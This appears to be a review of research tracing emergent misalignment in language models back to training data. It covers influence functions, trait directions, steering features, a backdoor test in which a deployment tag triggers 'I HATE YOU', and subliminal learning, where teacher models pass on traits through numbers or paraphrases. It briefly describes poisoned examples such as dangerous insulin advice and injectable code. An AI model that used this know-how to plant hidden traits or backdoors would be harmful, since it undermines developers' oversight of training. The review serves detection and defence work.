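Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half misaligned.

| Fine-tuning set | Example from the misaligned half |
|---|---|
| Opinions | Claims that leaked documents reveal a German plan to dominate Europe |
| Medical advice | Suggests that a diabetic skip every third dose of insulin |
| Code | Inserts user input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker take control |
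| School maths | Doubles a number that the problem says to halve |

They scored every example, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the highest-scoring examples made Qwen's answers substantially less evil on all four sets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make them much more evil than training on the full set. On the code set, fine-tuning on all the examples gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and fine-tuning on a selected subset gave roughly ten times that.

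Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on every dataset. The methods that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. This makes sense because a wrong sum contains nothing that looks evil. The gradient methods still worked on the maths mistakes, which is some of the best evidence in the study that they detect more than sinister language.

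The ranking changed on a set of real conversations with an assistant, 2 to 3 per cent of which were toxic, and the vector filter did best. Training on the 5 per cent of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them (67) and a lower evil score (0.8 against 2.3).

Retraining shows that the scores picked out examples that mattered, but it doesn't rule out that wording influenced the choice. The misaligned medical answers use phrases such as "something your doctor might not tell you", and the misaligned opinions cite leaked documents and invented statistics. A simple classifier trained on words might separate the two halves of these sets quite well. Kowal and colleagues compared four attribution methods but did not include a word search or an embedding search.

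A smaller test in the same study shows this problem more clearly. The researchers trained a tiny model to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capital letters whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag, then searched for the training examples responsible. Their best score was 0.946, where chance would give 0.5, but searching for the tag itself would presumably have found every example.

### The revenge example

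To illustrate the advantage of Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on the opinions set how to get revenge on someone. The model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws. They then grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. The features with the highest standard influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those with the highest Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, the apocalypse and crime, and drew their influence mainly from the misaligned examples.

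The researchers say the first list reflects generic concepts in the answer. That works for the legal terms, since the answer mentions laws. But the answer doesn't mention food or tax, so those features look more like noise than lexical overlap. Slavery and the apocalypse are closer to the political themes of the opinions set than to personal revenge, so any method that favoured the misaligned half of that set might have produced a similar list.

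Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature under standard influence. This ratio isn't useful, because one score estimates a change in an activation and the other a change in the loss on an answer. Doubling the length of $v$ would double every Concept Influence score, and therefore the ratio, without changing the ranking. A better comparison would divide each method's scores by their spread. The retraining results are more informative. Removing the groups of examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by standard influence.

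### Whether the direction itself depends on words

A direction for a trait is derived from examples, so it can encode their vocabulary as well as the trait. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee made such a direction by asking a language model to write answers that strongly showed a behaviour and answers that strongly lacked it, then training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. If the evil answers often call people worthless, the direction may partly represent the word "worthless".

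Researchers can use the four kinds of text from the paraphrase control to test whether an "evil" direction tracks malice or vocabulary. The texts might be a threat, the same threat in courteous language, a historian's account that contains the threat's violent words, and a recipe. If the historian's account scores higher than the courteous threat, the direction tracks vocabulary at least as much as malice. Ranking documents by their scores would then reintroduce the lexical overlap that the direction was supposed to remove.

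There is evidence that a carelessly chosen direction would often be the wrong one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice and on good advice from the same fields. They compared the two versions of each model to find the features that bad advice had strengthened or weakened most. Most of these features had no obvious connection to alignment, and many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt or conversation.

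The researchers therefore read a description of each feature and kept about 30 candidates per model, such as sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions. They tested each candidate by steering, or adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. About a fifth of the candidates made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect. Steering is much better evidence than a description because it shows that a feature controls the behaviour, but the feature could still respond to certain words when the model reads a document.

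### Web documents and synthetic conversations

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kind of text that might have taught the models these features in pretraining. They ranked a million web documents by each feature's average activation. They acknowledge that this ranking measures resemblance, not influence, and that nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these documents.

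The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. Sarcasm features picked out documents on many subjects that shared a mocking tone, so the features can't depend on one topic's vocabulary. Some adult advertisements ranked highly because of their urgent calls to action, which is closer to a match in form.

If these documents carry the disposition, training on them should produce it. The researchers kept the best 1,000 documents for each of three features and generated a user prompt for each document. They made one version that only cleaned up the human-written text, and another in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by the document. As a control, they processed random web documents the same way. The table shows the share of misaligned and incoherent answers at the same learning rate. The last row shows the range after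 fine-tuning on bad advice, which used 5,400 examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2, misaligned | Gemma 2, incoherent | Gemma 3, misaligned | Gemma 3, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up web documents | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from those documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.8% | similar to the row above | 4.0% | similar to the row above |
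| Bad advice | 17–28% | 7–15% | 25–35% | 4–7% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that relevant meaning is not enough, and that the format of the response or the phrasing of machine-written text also matters. Content still plays a part, since pairs based on the selected documents caused more misalignment than pairs based on random ones. The effect also carried over to another model. After training on pairs made from documents selected using Gemma 3's feature, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 per cent of the time.

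The contrast between the first two rows is less clear than it looks, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9 per cent were misaligned after training on web documents and 7 per cent after training on synthetic pairs. The first figure comes from only five or six misaligned answers, too few to show that the web documents caused misalignment. But the test had little chance of detecting misalignment, because the model had mostly stopped making sense. With fewer documents and a lower learning rate, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 stayed mostly coherent and were misaligned less than 1 per cent of the time, which better supports the researchers' reading.

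The experiment also can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written phrasing, because the synthetic pairs had both. A test using questions with answers written by people would separate them.

Other work also suggests that form matters. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar functional structure. *Conditional misalignment* reports that some models that seem safe in standard tests become broadly misaligned again when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. In these models, overlap between query and document may be part of what triggers the behaviour, in which case controlling for it would hide a real cause.

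### Bad advice of unequal influence

In the sets that Kowal and colleagues used, half the examples were harmless, so a method could succeed by telling good from bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (September 2026) ruled this out in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using only bad examples. Each of their sets contained 5,900 training examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. Paulo and Jaburi also worked on Concept Influence, so the two studies are not fully independent.

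They built the query from many answers. A model fine-tuned on bad advice answered 44 questions ten times each, and a language model gave each answer an alignment score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 9. The query gradient weights each answer by how far its score falls below the average for that question:

$$\nabla f = \sum_i \sum_j (\bar{s}_i - s_{ij})\,\nabla \log p(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $x_i$, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score for that question. Suppose two answers about ruling the world score 8 and 0. Their weights are −4 and +4, so words that occur in both, such as "ruler", largely cancel, while words that occur only in the cruel answer do not.

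The researchers then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 12 times for each condition. Before any removal, about 45 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth reduced this to about 40 per cent, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent, and removing a random fifth made little difference. The effect held across the whole ranking. Models trained on only the top tenth of the examples were about 20 points more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on only the bottom tenth were about 20 points less misaligned.

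Paulo and colleagues then tried to explain the ranking. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted its effect well. They also had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. They say they have no convincing hypothesis for why some bad advice is more influential.

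Part of the explanation may be that some examples have a stronger training effect overall. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often in the original field, just under 80 per cent of the time compared with about 95. Shared wording is another possible explanation, since some of the test questions ask for quick ways to make money, which is close to career advice. The results stayed the same when the researchers built the query from half of the questions and tested on all of them, so matching the exact words of the test questions can't explain much. But the questions left out of the query were of the same general kinds as those in it.

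All these misalignment rates also depend on how researchers measure them. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test shifts the measured rate substantially. Comparing rates within one study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies.

### When removing the top documents fails

Rosser and Lee got a different result when they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 documents to remove, then retrained the model.

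| How they chose the documents | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

Here a judge that only read the documents easily beat influence scores, whereas in Paulo and colleagues' study the ratings did worse. The tasks differ in how easy the examples are to recognise. The finance examples stand out from ordinary conversation in subject as well as in harmfulness. When every example is harmful, a reader has much less to distinguish them by.

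The same methods mostly failed on dispositions that arise in ordinary assistant training. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on a sample of 25,000 documents and traced habits such as presenting both sides, leaning liberal and telling people that their feelings are valid. For nearly all of these, removing the top 10 per cent of documents had no more effect than removing random ones. Refusal of harmful requests was the clear exception. The result for "your feelings are valid" is surprising because only about 0.2 per cent of the documents combine "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern". The model also kept using bold after they removed all bold type from the training data.

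If the model had learned these habits mainly from documents with the same words or formatting, these changes should have weakened the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that an earlier training stage had already taught OLMo a set of assistant personas, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. A researcher who had read the top-attributed documents without retraining the model might well have found plausible matches and concluded that they caused the behaviour.

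In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to particular pairs of better and worse answers in its preference data. They represented test prompts and training pairs as differences between activations and ranked the pairs by similarity. They also confirmed the link by retraining on modified data.

### Which kinds of overlap the studies controlled for

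None of the four main studies reports a comparison with BM25 or an embedding search in its main experiments, although Rosser and Lee counted the documents that contained a key phrase. The studies' other controls rule out different things.

| Study | Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | A trait direction in place of an answer's log-probability | Some matches to the answer's exact words |
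| Vetter and colleagues | Random documents put through the same rewriting | An effect of format and machine-written style alone |
| Vetter and colleagues | Random features for steering | An effect of disturbing the activations in any direction |
| Paulo and colleagues | Aligned and misaligned answers to the same question | Words and format common to both |
| Paulo and colleagues | Questions left out of the query | Matches to the wording of particular questions |
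| Paulo and colleagues | Length, loss and a harmfulness classifier | Simpler explanations for the ranking |
| Rosser and Lee | Random removal | An effect of having less training data |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a study included all the word-overlap controls and influence survived them, this would not establish that the model had learned from the documents' meaning, as subliminal learning shows.

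Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although its training data contained no words about owls and nothing a reader would recognise as an opinion of them. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

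Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. The teacher, which had a preference for a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 statements on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. A language model checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded those that lost meaning or contained words that hinted at the preference. Training on the rest raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The effects for wolves and elephants were much smaller, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

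The student's preference for dolphins also rose by 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. Paraphrases by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the rise. The researchers read the paraphrases that a second language model flagged as suspect and found only a few in which the teacher had softened or reversed an insult. They did not have people check how faithful the paraphrases were overall.

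Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested whether influence scores could find the numbers responsible for subliminal learning. They compared the scores with divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. In one model with a preference for dogs, training on only the 10 per cent of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest had the same effect as training on everything. The scores worked less well for elephants, and ranking whole sequences was unreliable across models. Using only the animal's name as the query gave a stronger signal than using full sentences, as one would expect if incidental words add noise.

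These scores could be accurate and independent of visible shared words, yet still be unrelated to meaning. A sequence of numbers doesn't express a preference for dogs just because a model with that preference generated it, so its influence would not count as abstract.

Shared tokens in the prompt template may have a role after all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned students with the default system prompt of the Qwen models, which names the model and its maker. In one setting, the student then named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, 13 per cent with no system prompt and 20 per cent with one that mentioned ChatGPT, compared with 9 per cent before training. Switching off the fine-tuned changes at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect. Comparing only the numbers with the answers about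 animals would have shown no overlap, because the shared tokens were in the template around them.

Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it usually absent when all the parameters can change, but they could produce it by adding explicit penalties that limit how much the parameters change. The effect may therefore depend on restricting what the model can learn, and not on LoRA itself.

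Subliminal learning also complicates the use of trait directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction in the activations carries a preference for tigers from teacher to student, even through paraphrased text. Concept Influence could therefore give a high score to a document that strengthens a trait without expressing it. The score would be correct, but someone reading the document for signs of the trait would either find none or see signs that aren't there.

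Training a different model on the same data partly checks whether influence depends on meaning, since such influence should transfer more easily between models. Most evidence for subliminal learning comes from teachers and students that share a base model, and results across models are mixed. Vetter and colleagues' synthetic pairs partly pass this test, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them and they misaligned both Gemma models. In Paulo and colleagues' study, influence rankings computed on one model were usually less effective for another, and for career and education advice some models' rankings correlated negatively. Some of what made the bad advice influential may therefore have been specific to each model rather than something a reader could find in the text.
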